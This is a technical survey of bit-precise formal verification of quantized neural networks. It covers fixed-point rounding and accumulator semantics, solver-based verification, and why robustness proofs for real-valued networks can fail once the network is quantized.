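# Bit-Precise Formal Verification of Quantized Neural Networks

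## What a quantized network computes and what it means to verify one

Bit-precise verification of a quantized neural network proves mathematically how the network behaves when it runs in low-bit arithmetic. A quantized network stores its weights, and often its intermediate values, as numbers of a few bits. The device that runs it rounds and clamps values at every layer, so the network's outputs differ from those of a network that computes with exact real numbers. A bit-precise proof accounts for each rounding and clamping operation exactly as the hardware or software performs it. Most verifiers analyze the real-valued network instead, and Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, point out that a proof about that network guarantees nothing about the quantized one.

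Networks usually train in 16- or 32-bit floating point. Engineers quantize them to small integers to save memory and computation. Moving from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for stored values by a factor of 4 and the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, according to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021).

The networks in most of this work are feed-forward ReLU networks, which compute in layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero (this last step is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit). A classifier has one output neuron per class, and its answer is the class whose neuron has the largest value.

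### Fixed-point numbers, scales and zero points

A fixed-point number is an integer read as a fraction with a fixed number of binary digits after the point. With $F$ fractional bits the integer $q$ stands for $q/2^F$, so 4 fractional bits give steps of 1/16. Converting a real number $u$ takes a multiplication, a rounding and a clamp:

$$q = \mathrm{clamp}(\mathrm{round}(2^F u),\ L,\ U)$$

Here $L$ and $U$ are the smallest and largest integers that the format can hold, and clamping replaces any value outside that range with the nearer limit. An unsigned format of $Q$ bits runs from 0 to $2^Q-1$, and a signed one from $-2^{Q-1}$ to $2^{Q-1}-1$. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, give the example of 1.2345 in a signed format with 4 bits, 2 of them fractional. Multiplying by 4 gives 4.938, which rounds to 5 and represents 1.25. In the same format, 3 becomes 12, but the largest available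 integer is 7, so the network uses 1.75 instead of 3.

Deep learning frameworks use a more general conversion with two constants. The scale $s$ is the size of one step, and it can be any positive real number. The zero point $z$ is the integer that stands for the real number 0. With $b$ bits, unsigned,

$$q = \mathrm{clamp}(\mathrm{round}(r/s) + z,\ 0,\ 2^b-1), \qquad r \approx s\,(q - z).$$

The zero point ensures that quantization represents real zero exactly. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, required this because implementations often pad array borders with zeros. Fixed-point numbers are the special case $s = 2^{-F}$ and $z = 0$, in which rescaling is a bit shift. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, still define quantization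 with the same scale-and-zero-point formula.

Suppose 8 bits have to cover the range from −1 to 3. The scale is then 4/255, about 0.0157, and the zero point is 64. The number 0.5 becomes 96, which translates back to about 0.502. The number 4 is outside the range, so it is clamped and translates back to about 2.996. The rounding error is at most half the scale, while the clamping error grows with the distance from the range. A larger scale reduces clamping but makes rounding coarser, so whoever quantizes a network has to trade one error against the other.

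### One neuron by hand

Zhang and colleagues work through a small network with 4 fractional bits throughout. Its two real inputs are 0.616 and 0.114. Multiplied by 16 they are 9.856 and 1.824, which round to 10 and 2. The first hidden neuron has the integer weights 9 and −20 and no bias, and real weights of 0.58 and −1.23 round to exactly these integers. The weighted sum is

$$9 \cdot 10 - 20 \cdot 2 = 50.$$

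Both factors in each product have 4 fractional bits, so the sum has 8, and 50 represents 50/256. The device divides by 16 to return to 4 fractional bits. That gives 3.125, which rounds to 3.

| Quantity | Real-valued network | Integer | What the integer stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0.616 | 10 | 0.625 |
| Second input | 0.114 | 2 | 0.125 |
| First weight | 0.58 | 9 | 0.5625 |
| Second weight | −1.23 | −20 | −1.25 |
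| Weighted sum | 0.21706 | 50 | 0.1953 |
| Output | 0.21706 | 3 | 0.1875 |

About three quarters of the gap between 0.21706 and 0.1875 comes from rounding the inputs and weights, and the rest from rounding the sum. In this format the clamp runs from 0 to 63, and its lower end does the work of the ReLU. If the inputs were 2 and 10 instead, the sum would be −182, the division and rounding would give −11, and the clamp would return 0. (Round-to-nearest is itself a choice; some devices truncate.)

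The complete network's two outputs are 0.499 and 0.640 in real arithmetic and 8 and 10 in integer arithmetic, so both versions choose the second class. Ties also need a rule, and Zhang and colleagues choose the first of the tied classes. Ties are rare with real-valued outputs but common when outputs can only be whole numbers from 0 to 63, so a proof has to handle them correctly.

The device computes the sum, here 50, in an accumulator, a register wider than the numbers being multiplied. The largest product of two unsigned 8-bit integers is 65,025, which needs 16 bits. Jacob and colleagues use a signed 32-bit accumulator, which can hold the sum of about 33,000 products of that size.

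With general scales and zero points the same neuron computes

$$q_{\text{out}} = z_{\text{out}} + M \sum_j (w_j - z_w)(x_j - z_x), \qquad M = \frac{s_w s_x}{s_{\text{out}}},$$

where $w_j$ and $x_j$ are the stored integers for the weights and inputs, and the bias, left out here, is one more term. In the worked example every scale is 1/16 and every zero point is 0, so $M$ is 1/16, which is the division by 16 above. In general $M$ is not a power of two, and Jacob and colleagues replace it by an integer multiplication and a shift so that no floating-point number remains when the network runs. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, break a layer into four steps that a verifier can encode one by one: compute the scaled sum, round it, clamp it to the integer range, and take the maximum of the result and the zero point. The maximum is the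 ReLU, since the zero point stands for 0.

### When engineers quantize, and what

Quantization after training converts a finished floating-point network with little or no data. Nagel and colleagues find that in most cases this is enough to reach 8 bits with accuracy close to the original. Jacob and colleagues saw significant accuracy losses on small models and name two common causes. The we

ights of different channels in one layer can differ in range by a factor of more than 100 while sharing one scale, and a few outlying weights can enlarge the scale, so that all the other weights are represented less precisely.

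Engineers can instead simulate quantization during training. The forward pass rounds weights and activations (the outputs of neurons) at the points where the device will round them, while the stored weights stay in floating point so that training can still adjust them by small amounts. The simulation runs in floating point and only approximates the integer computation. So whichever route the engineers took, the object to verify is the integer network produced by the conversion, not the training graph.

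A second choice is what to quantize. Some schemes, common for large language models, quantize only the weights, which saves storage but leaves the activations, and therefore the sums, in floating point. Others quantize both weights and activations, as in the worked neuron. The two kinds of scheme need different proofs because integer addition gives the same result in any order if nothing overflows, whereas floating-point addition rounds at every step, so the order can change the result.

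### The verification query

A verification query consists of a condition $\varphi$ on the inputs, the function $f$ that the network computes, and a condition $\psi$ on the outputs. The statement to prove is that every input satisfying the first condition leads to an output satisfying the second:

$$\varphi(x) \wedge f(x) = y \implies \psi(y).$$

Solvers are built to search for solutions, so verifiers hand them the opposite question, whether any input satisfies

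$$\varphi(x) \wedge f(x) = y \wedge \neg\psi(y).$$

A solution is a counterexample, an actual input on which the network violates the property. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the property holds.

The hidden neuron from above is small enough to verify by hand. Suppose each of its integer inputs, 10 and 2, can vary by at most 1, which gives nine possible input pairs. The smallest weighted sum is 21, at (9, 3), and 21/16 rounds to 1. The output is therefore always at least 1, but it is not always at least 2, and (9, 3) is the counterexample. The query must include the final rounding, because an analysis that skipped it would report a second violation of the latter property at (10, 3), where the sum is 30 and 30/16 is 1.875. The device rounds this to 2, which satisfies the property.

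The definition of $f$ must therefore include its arithmetic. Henzinger and colleagues treat the real-valued, floating-point and $k$-bit versions of a network as three different functions, and they regard a specification as incomplete until it names one of them. VNN-LIB 1.0, the field's common query language, gave users no way to state which number type the solver should assume. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives every declared input and output a type, such as float32 or int16, and defines a query as satisfiable when some input makes all its assertions true. Solvers that work in real numbers can still be used, but only on queries that declare the type to be real, and whoever writes such a query accepts that the answer may be unsound for the network as it runs. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) frames the same task as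 reachability, which means deciding whether any input that satisfies one set of linear constraints produces an output that satisfies another.

The property that most experiments in this field test is local robustness. For an input $x_0$ and a radius $r$ it requires

$$\forall x:\ \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le r \implies \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x_0)),$$

where $\|x - x_0\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single coordinate. For an image, this means that changing every pixel by up to $r$ never changes the classification. In a quantized network the pixels are integers, so the region contains finitely many inputs and one could in principle run them all. In practice a 28-by-28-pixel image with $r = 1$ has up to $3^{784}$ neighbors, a number with 375 digits.

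### Soundness, completeness and the solvers

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness and completeness both depend on the arithmetic the verifier models. A verifier that is sound and complete for real numbers can still report a false property of an 8-bit network as proved, or give a false counterexample to a true one.

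The exact methods translate the network and the query into a problem for a general-purpose solver. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a Boolean formula. This suits binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all plus or minus one. An SMT solver does the same for formulas over other kinds of objects, such as numbers or bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) uses bit-vectors because their operations match those of the hardware, including shifts and overflow. An integer linear program describes the network with linear constraints over whole-number variables, and an optimizer searches for a solution. Zhang and colleagues introduced this approach for quantized networks with more than one bit.

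Abstract interpretation gives up completeness for speed. It encloses all permitted inputs in a simple shape and passes that shape through the network layer by layer, with each new shape enclosing everything the layer can produce. If the final shape satisfies the property, so does the network. With intervals as the shapes, the worked neuron has an output between 1 and 5 on its nine inputs, which is exact. The bounds become looser over several layers. If the next layer subtracted this neuron from an identical copy, the result would always be 0, but interval analysis would give the range from −4 to 4 because it does not track that the two values move together.

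Gradient-based search for counterexamples is neither sound nor complete for deciding a property, though any counterexample it finds is easy to confirm by running the network. Huang and colleagues first try gradient search and interval analysis, which take less compute, and then use the integer program for the cases that remain undecided.

### Who needs such proofs

Low-bit networks run on ordinary consumer hardware. Google adopted Jacob and colleagues' scheme of 8-bit weights and activations and 32-bit biases in TensorFlow Lite, its software for running networks on phones and other small devices. For a photo app, testing on sample images is probably enough. The demand for proof comes from fields where a regulator has to approve the system. Of these, aviation has gone furthest in addressing quantization in its guidance.

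The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) mentions quantization in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. It says an applicant should document any optimization of a trained model that may affect its behavior and assess the effect. Under a separate objective, IMP-06, the applicant should verify that no transformation between the trained model and the one that runs on board has adversely altered the model's defined properties. EASA expects "specific verification methods (e.g. formal methods)" to be necessary for this. It is more reserved about formal methods for robustness, which it calls promising but apparently limited to local evaluations in the current state of research.

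In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and the aerospace supplier Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could help meet EASA's certification objectives on stability, robustness and intended behavior. Researchers from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA lead a chair on small and compressed models at the Toulouse institute ANITI. They aim to formally verify these models down to their low-level execution on hardware accelerators.

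## Why a property proved for the real-valued network can fail after quantization

Giacobbe and colleagues show, with an example small enough to compute by hand, that a property proved for the real-valued network can fail after quantization. A proof about the real-valued network is therefore not enough to verify the quantized one.

### Truncation in a short chain of neurons

A chain of operations multiplies its input by 3/2, subtracts the result from 1, and multiplies by 3/2 again. For the input 1/2, exact arithmetic gives 3/4, then 1/4, then 3/8. One fractional bit is enough to store every weight and bias exactly, so quantization changes only the intermediate values. After each multiplication, the device truncates the result, dropping the digits that do not fit.

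| Arithmetic | After multiplying by 3/2 | After subtracting from 1 | After multiplying by 3/2 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 3 fractional bits | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 2 fractional bits | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 fractional bit | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With 2 fractional bits, numbers come in steps of 1/4, so the device truncates the last product from 3/8 to 1/4. With 1 fractional bit, it truncates the first product too, from 3/4 to 1/2. Subtracting this smaller product leaves a larger value, and the final result is too large even though the last truncation lowers it.

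If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the amounts that the first and second truncation remove, the result is

$$\tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{3}{2}e_1 - e_2.$$

With 1 fractional bit, both amounts are 1/4 and the result is 1/8 too high. A second bit eliminates $e_1$ but only halves $e_2$, so the result is 1/8 too low. With a single truncation, an extra bit can only bring the truncated number closer to its true value or leave it unchanged. With two truncations and a negative weight between them, the errors partly cancel, and an extra bit can reduce this cancellation. Rounding to nearest does not solve the problem, because even a single rounded number can alternate between too high and too low as bits are added. With ties rounded up, 5/16 becomes 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8 with 1, 2 and 3 fractional bits, which is too high, too low and too high again.

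Suppose a classifier outputs "high" when the result of the chain exceeds 5/16 and "low" otherwise. For the input 1/2, only the version with 2 fractional bits outputs "low".

If the input ranges from 0 to 1/2 and the right answer is "high", the worst case is 1/2, because in every version the result never rises as the input grows. The classifier is therefore robust on this range in exact arithmetic and with 1 or 3 fractional bits, but not with 2.

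Lack of robustness is not monotone in the number of fractional bits either. Let the input range from 1/2 to 1, with "low" as the correct classification. At 1, every version outputs 0, because 1 minus 3/2 is negative and the ReLU replaces it with zero. At 1/2, only the version with 2 fractional bits still classifies the input as "low", so it is the only version that is robust on this range. More bits usually help because they shrink the largest error that truncation can cause. However, they do not shrink the actual error at every input, and classification near the threshold depends on that error.

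### Three kinds of wrong verdict

An attack is a permitted input that the network misclassifies. Applying a verification result for the real-valued network to the quantized one can go wrong in three ways. All three occur with the classifier above when the device has 2 fractional bits.

- **Missed attack.** On inputs from 0 to 1/2 the real-valued network is robust, while the quantized network fails at 1/2. Giacobbe and colleagues call this a false negative.
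- **False alarm.** On inputs from 1/2 to 1 the real-valued network has an attack at 1/2, while the quantized network is robust. This is their false positive.
- **Invalid attack.** On inputs from 1/4 to 1, with "low" as the right answer, both networks are vulnerable. A verifier may return 1/2 as its attack on the real-valued network, but the quantized network classifies 1/2 correctly. An attack that does work on it is 1/4.

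A missed attack is the dangerous case, since the proof certifies a property that the device lacks. A false alarm may lead engineers to reject or retrain a network that was fine. With an invalid attack, the verdict is correct, but an engineer who replays the attack on the device will see a correct output and may wrongly conclude that the device is safe.

### How often verdicts change on a digit classifier

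To find out how common these errors are, Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network has 890 neurons, with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. After training, they quantized it to widths from 6 to 10 bits, with 2 to 6 of them fractional, and kept the input pixels at 8 bits in every version. They checked local robustness on the first 300 test images, allowing each pixel to change by 1 on the first 200 images and by 2 on the rest.

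They verified the real-valued network with Reluplex, a complete verifier for ReLU networks, and the quantized ones with their own bit-vector method, which supplied the correct verdicts. At least one method ran out of time on 56 images, leaving 244 with a verdict at every width. Reluplex does not model floating-point rounding, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses specially built networks to show that leading verifiers do not cover everything a deployed floating-point network can do.

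| Bits | Missed attacks | False alarms | Invalid attacks | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% | 8% | 73.4% | 69.7% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% | 6% | 91.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% | 10% | 92.2% | 88.9% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 20% | 94.3% | 91.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 20% | 95.5% | 91.4% |
| Real-valued | – | – | – | 94.7% | 91.4% |

Standard accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share on which no permitted change produces a wrong answer. In the last row, standard accuracy comes from the floating-point network. Missed attacks and false alarms are shares of all 244 images, so 25.0% is 61 images and 0.4% is one image.

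Most of the 61 missed attacks on the 6-bit network are probably ordinary mistakes by a badly degraded network, which any accuracy test would reveal. The network misclassifies 65 of the 244 unperturbed images and fails the robustness check on 74. If the study counts a misclassified image as vulnerable, as the small gap between the two accuracies suggests, only 9 vulnerable images needed a perturbation, so at least 52 of the missed attacks were ordinary misclassifications. The 7-bit network illustrates the problem better. Its accuracy is a respectable 91.8%, yet the real-valued network's robustness proof does not hold for it on 16 images. By the same count, it may classify up to 13 of those correctly until someone perturbs them.

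At 10 bits, the real-valued and quantized networks are each robust on 223 images, but the two sets of images differ. The totals match only because one missed attack and one false alarm cancel out. Giacobbe and colleagues also found images on which the 7-bit network is robust while the 9- and 10-bit networks are not, so the non-monotonicity of the small chain also occurs in a trained network.

The percentage of invalid attacks seems to rise with precision. Among images on which both networks are vulnerable, 1 of 13 attacks failed at 6 bits and 4 of 20 failed at 10 bits. Giacobbe and colleagues read this trend as a sign that attacks have to be more precisely targeted at higher precision, but with so few cases that is at most a plausible guess.

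The 56 excluded images may also make the disagreement look rarer than it is. Zhang and colleagues found in their own experiments that problems are hardest for solvers when the permitted change is close to the largest the network can withstand. The undecided images are therefore likely to be borderline cases, where a small rounding error is most likely to change the verdict.

### What accuracy tests and simulated attacks overlook

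An engineer could skip the real-valued proof and attack the quantized network directly. Giacobbe and colleagues did this with the iterative fast gradient sign method, which repeatedly shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that, according to the gradient, makes the right answer less likely. The method found an attack for every vulnerable image on the real-valued and 10-bit networks. It missed attacks on 0.8% of the 244 images at 8 and 9 bits, 1.2% at 6 bits, and 1.6% at 7 bits, which is about one in ten of the vulnerable images at 7 bits. Rounding probably explains part of this, because it turns the network into a step function whose true gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker has to follow an approximation.

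At 6 and 7 bits, gradient search misses far fewer attacks than the transferred proof. At 9 bits, however, gradient search misses attacks on two images and the transferred proof on one. For finding faults in a network of very low precision, attacking it directly is evidently the better shortcut, though neither method can show that no attack exists.

Standard accuracy is an even weaker guide to how many bits a network needs. In this study, it passes 90% at 7 bits, while robust accuracy passes 90% only at 9 bits.

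Giacobbe and colleagues then tested a property unrelated to attacks. They used a public dataset of 1,000 students to train a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons to predict mathematics scores from 0 to 100. Its inputs included gender, parents' level of education, lunch plan and whether the student had taken a preparation course. In the data, female students average 63.63 points and male students 68.73, so a network can easily learn to use gender.

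The solver received two copies of the quantized network, one for each of two hypothetical students who differed only in gender. It searched for a pair of such students whose predicted scores differed by more than a limit $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ until no such pair existed gave the largest possible gap between the scores.

| Bits | Mean error on test data (points) | Largest gap between twins (points) |
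|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.46 | 22 |
| 7 | 4.14 | 17 |
| 8 | 4.37 | 16 |
| 9 | 4.38 | 15 |
| 10 | 4.59 | 15 |

The mean error varies by less than half a point and is largest at 10 bits, where the gap between twins is smallest. Someone who chose the width by test error would pick 7 bits and miss that the gap had grown by 2 points and that removing one more bit would add another 5. The gap is a maximum over all combinations of features, including some that may describe no real student, so it does not measure how the network treats people on average. The gap grew steadily as bits fell in this one small network, but the arithmetic does not guarantee the same pattern in others.

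### More bits and simulated quantization during training

Zhang and colleagues report a more consistent relationship between bits and robustness. They trained networks of three architectures on MNIST at 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits, simulating quantization during training. The 12 networks all have an accuracy between 96.80% and 97.58%, but their robustness differs much more. Under the same permitted change, networks with more bits were robust on more of the images that the solver decided.

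They also computed the largest pixel change a network can withstand on a given image. For the architecture with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, the average was 5 brightness levels at 4 bits and 9 at 6 bits. They conclude that more bits can greatly improve robustness when training simulates quantization. They contrast this with quantization after training, where Giacobbe and colleagues found that robustness sometimes rises and sometimes falls as bits are added.

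The contrast is weaker than it seems. Robust accuracy in the earlier study also never falls as bits are added, rising from 69.7% at 6 bits to 91.4% at 9 and 10 bits. The non-monotonicity in that study concerns individual images, whereas Zhang and colleagues report only shares and averages, which can rise even if the network does worse on many images with more bits. An average therefore can't show whether a property proved for one image or region of inputs still holds when the number of bits changes.

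Two features of the experiment limit even the claim about averages. Each bit width was tested on a separately trained network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding bits to a given set of weights. The robust shares also cover only solved tasks, and the fraction solved varied widely. With a hidden layer of 100 neurons and a permitted change of 10, the solver decided every 8-bit task within two hours but only 27.6% of the 6-bit tasks, or about 26 images. The average radii likewise cover only the images solved, which were 59 of 100 at 4 bits and 68 of 100 at 6 bits. The difference in radius is large enough that the trend is probably real, but the size of the trend is uncertain.

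Accuracy was nearly the same at all four widths, so a team that simulates quantization during training and then picks the smallest network with acceptable accuracy may lose a good deal of robustness without noticing.

### Evidence from newer networks

No later study seems to have repeated the image-by-image comparison of verdicts. Recent studies instead measure how often quantization changes the classification of an unperturbed input. If the original network was robust at that input, such a change also makes the robustness verdict wrong for the quantized network, which fails at the center of the region that the proof covers.

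Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, give an example in which quantizing to 4 bits, with steps of 1/15, changes the classification. The input 0.7 and the weight 0.9 each lie halfway between two steps and round up, to 11/15 and 14/15. The original neuron computes 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.63, which is exactly 0, so the first class scores 0 and the network chooses the second, which scores 0.01. In the quantized network, the same calculation gives about 0.054, which is then rounded up to 1/15, and the network chooses the first class. For the input 0.8, both networks choose the first class.

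Trained networks and their quantized versions sometimes give different answers on the same test input. Experiments measured this on MNIST and two tables of personal records, one for predicting income and one for predicting credit default. The networks were small, with either two hidden layers of 50 neurons or a few convolutional layers. The quantized networks agreed with the originals on 96.84% to 99.83% of the inputs at 8 bits and on at least 99.87% at 12 bits. On MNIST, the fully connected network changed its answer on about 1.3% of the images at 8 bits and 0.01% at 16 bits. Simulating quantization during training did not remove the disagreement. On the two tables of records, 8-bit networks trained this way agreed with their originals on 98.85% to 99.86% of the inputs.

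Small differences between a quantized network and the original can accumulate when the network's outputs determine its next inputs. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen simulated 10,000 encounters between two aircraft, in which networks based on the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu selected a maneuver every second for 300 seconds. The flight paths differed from those of the floating-point networks by an average of 4,669 feet at 16 bits, 18,202 at 12, 72,104 at 8 and 1,295,527 at 4. The last figure is about 245 miles, farther than such an aircraft could fly in five minutes, so the figures are probably sums over the whole flight. They still show that even the 12-bit and 16-bit networks did not reproduce the original decisions exactly. In one plotted encounter, the 4-bit networks brought the aircraft within 500 feet of each other, while the 8-bit networks also left the original path but kept the aircraft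 a safe distance apart.

In larger image classifiers, the effect of quantization depends heavily on the network. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) reports that conversion to 8 bits lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 73.0% to 66.5%, while two other architectures lost only 1 to 2 points. In *ProCerDCL* (2026), simulated 8-bit quantization changed the prediction on only 2 of 400 unperturbed inputs. However, a small effect on familiar data does not guarantee a small effect on other data. In *Recti-Q* (2026), quantizing the weights of vision transformers to 4 bits lowered their accuracy by less than 1 point on ImageNet, the usual benchmark of photographs, but one of them lost more than 4 points on sketches.

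Some evidence, however, suggests that 8-bit quantization does little harm to robustness. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites work by Costa and colleagues in which 8-bit networks on small devices withstood some attacks better than their full-precision counterparts. In *AERIAL* (2026), Rehman and Shafique attacked networks that decode imagined movements from brain signals. The attacks lowered the accuracy of one network, EEGNet, from 57.4% to 22.8% in floating point and from 57.4% to 22.6% at 8 bits. Attacks built for either version were more than 99% as effective on the other.

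These results are consistent with the MNIST study, where few verdicts changed at 8 bits or more. However, a transfer rate averaged over many inputs doesn't show which inputs' verdicts change.

Rehman and Shafique built their attacks on a floating-point simulation of the 8-bit network, so they also ran the quantized networks on an Nvidia Jetson board. Predictions for clean and attacked inputs matched the simulation in 97% to 98% of cases for EEGNet and in about 95% for a second network. The software on the board used 8-bit arithmetic where it could and 32-bit floating point elsewhere, so the network it ran differed from both the original and the simulated one.

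## Writing down the exact arithmetic that the device runs

A bit-precise proof starts from a written definition of every operation between the network's input and its output. The weights and the number of bits do not determine that definition. Two devices can hold the same 8-bit weights and still compute different functions, because they round, add or rescale differently. The definition has to settle at least these points:

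| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Rounding rule | Down, toward zero, or to the nearest integer |
| Ties (values halfway between two integers) | Up, away from zero, or to the even neighbor |
| Place of rounding | After each product, or once after the whole sum |
| Bias | Before or after rounding |
| Accumulator | Its width, and whether it wraps around or saturates on overflow |
| Rescaling factor | A power of two, an integer with a shift, or a floating-point number |
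| Scales | One per layer, or one per channel |
| Fused layers | Which layers the device merges into a single step |

### Rounding, ties and the bias

The rounding rules in common use disagree even on very small numbers:

| Rule | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | −2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Toward zero (truncation) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Nearest, ties up | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Nearest, ties away from zero | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
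| Nearest, ties to even | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

An arithmetic right shift, the usual way to divide a signed integer by a power of two, rounds down. Its result differs from truncation whenever the exact quotient is negative and not an integer.

Giacobbe and colleagues mix up these two rules. They write that the scaling step rounds toward zero, but the formula they give to the solver uses an arithmetic right shift. They also add the bias after this step. Suppose the scaled sum is −1/2 and the bias is 1. The shift rounds −1/2 to −1, so adding the bias gives 0, whereas truncation rounds it to 0 and the result is 1. The ReLU leaves both results unchanged, so the next layer's input depends on the rounding rule. Since the solver works on the formula, their verdicts on the digit classifier presumably hold for a device that shifts. The result for their small chain of neurons is the same under both rules,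 because its only negative product needs no rounding.

This discrepancy can pass through the ReLU because the device rounds before it adds the bias. If it added the bias first, shifting and truncation would round a total of zero or more to the same integer. Both would round a negative total to zero or less, and the ReLU would then return 0. The two methods could then disagree only where no ReLU follows, as in the output layer of many classifiers.

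Rounding of the inputs can also decide a verdict. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, consider a network that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 4x_2)$$

and must never output less than 2.7. For the input (0.749, 0.498) exact arithmetic gives 2.745. With 6 fractional bits they report 2.6867, which violates the property. Rounding both inputs down to multiples of 1/64 almost reproduces their figure, giving 2.6875. Rounding them to the nearest multiple gives 0.75 and 0.5, however, and the output is then 2.75, which satisfies the property.

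Published verification methods assume different rounding rules. Henzinger and colleagues round down, as do Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022) in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. Zhang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues round to nearest, and Debbas and colleagues round to nearest with ties to even. A proof that assumes one rule may not hold for a device that uses another.

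Ties are common when the device divides by a power of two. With 4 fractional bits, one possible sum in 16 lies exactly halfway between two outputs. The neuron with weights 9 and −20 produces such a sum, 40, on the inputs 20 and 7. Dividing by 16 gives 2.5, which becomes 3 if ties round up and 2 if they round to the even neighbor.

### The accumulator

Giacobbe and colleagues assume registers wide enough that no sum overflows, which is easy to check for a given network. A sum of $k$ products of signed $B$-bit integers fits in $2B + \lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ bits, so a neuron with 784 inputs of 8 bits needs at most 26 bits before the bias is added. A 32-bit accumulator is therefore safe, but a 16-bit one could overflow.

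If overflow is possible, the definition must state what happens next. Take a signed 8-bit register, which holds −128 to 127, and the sum 100 + 100 − 100. A saturating register stops at 127 and ends at 27. If it subtracts before the second addition, it ends at 100. A register that wraps around ends at 100 in either order, because wrapping gives the right total whenever the total itself fits. So saturation makes even integer addition depend on its order. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, assume saturating arithmetic and contrast it with the wraparound of integers in C. (The C standard in fact leaves the overflow of signed integers undefined, so a proof about a C program should rule it out.)

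Some models have no wide accumulator. *QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) includes sample code for a neuron that keeps every product in the same fixed-point type as the inputs, so it appears to round each product before adding it. For inputs 10 and 2, the products in the neuron above are 90 and −40. Adding them, dividing by 16 and rounding down gives 3, but dividing and rounding down each product before adding gives 5 + (−3) = 2.

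### Rescaling in TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch

TensorFlow Lite's reference code stores the rescaling factor $M$ as a 32-bit integer and a shift. By default it rounds twice, once after the integer multiplication and again after the shift. For $M = 1/16$ this means dividing by 2, rounding, dividing by 8 and rounding again. A sum of 55, which the same neuron produces on the inputs 15 and 4, becomes 27.5, then 28, then 3.5, then 4. The exact quotient is 3.4375, which a single rounding to nearest would turn into 3. A build option replaces the two roundings with one, so naming the runtime does not fully specify the arithmetic.

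FBGEMM, one of several PyTorch back ends, is a library for x86 processors. It converts the accumulator to a 32-bit floating-point number, multiplies it by a floating-point $M$, and rounds to nearest with ties to even. An "integer" network in PyTorch can therefore contain floating-point operations. A 32-bit float has only 24 significant bits, too few to represent every value of a 32-bit accumulator exactly.

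These versions do not all give the same result for a sum of 5 with $M = 1/10$. TensorFlow Lite's default code multiplies to get 4, divides by 8 to get 0.5, and rounds this tie up to 1. With single rounding, the result is 0 because the stored integer makes $M$ slightly smaller than 1/10. FBGEMM gets exactly 0.5 and rounds to the even neighbor, 0.

Huang and colleagues designed their encoding to capture the scheme in PyTorch and TensorFlow, and it is much closer than earlier ones. It gives each neuron's weights their own scale and zero point, whereas simpler models use one fixed-point format for a whole layer. Two differences may remain. Their inequalities for rounding,

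$$\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_0 \le 0.5, \qquad \hat{y}_0 - \hat{y}_1 \le 0.5 - \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat{y}_0$ is the value before rounding and $\hat{y}_1$ the integer after it, send ties up: for 2.5 they allow 3 but not 2. FBGEMM would return 2. With arbitrary scales an exact tie is rare, but a solver looks for precisely such rare inputs. Their formula also adds the bias after multiplying by $M$. A whole-number bias there can only move the output in full steps, while TensorFlow Lite adds a finer 32-bit bias to the accumulator before rescaling.

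The encoding must also match how the device fuses layers. A batch normalization layer shifts and rescales its inputs by constants that are fixed after training, so frameworks usually fold it into the weights and bias of the preceding layer. Huang and colleagues encode the folded layer. A model that keeps the two layers separate adds a rounding and a clamp that the device never performs. Suppose the preceding layer produces 300 and batch normalization halves it. The fused layer outputs 150, but a model that first clamps 300 to 255 outputs a value near 128. The device also quantizes its inputs, so the limits of the permitted input region must be quantized the same way.

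An easy test of the finished definition is to run it and the device on the same inputs and compare the integers after every layer. The inputs should include some that cause negative sums and rounding ties. A mismatch proves the definition wrong, but the test can miss errors. Mismatches are common enough to look for, as the brain-signal networks on the Nvidia board showed.

### When sums stay in floating point

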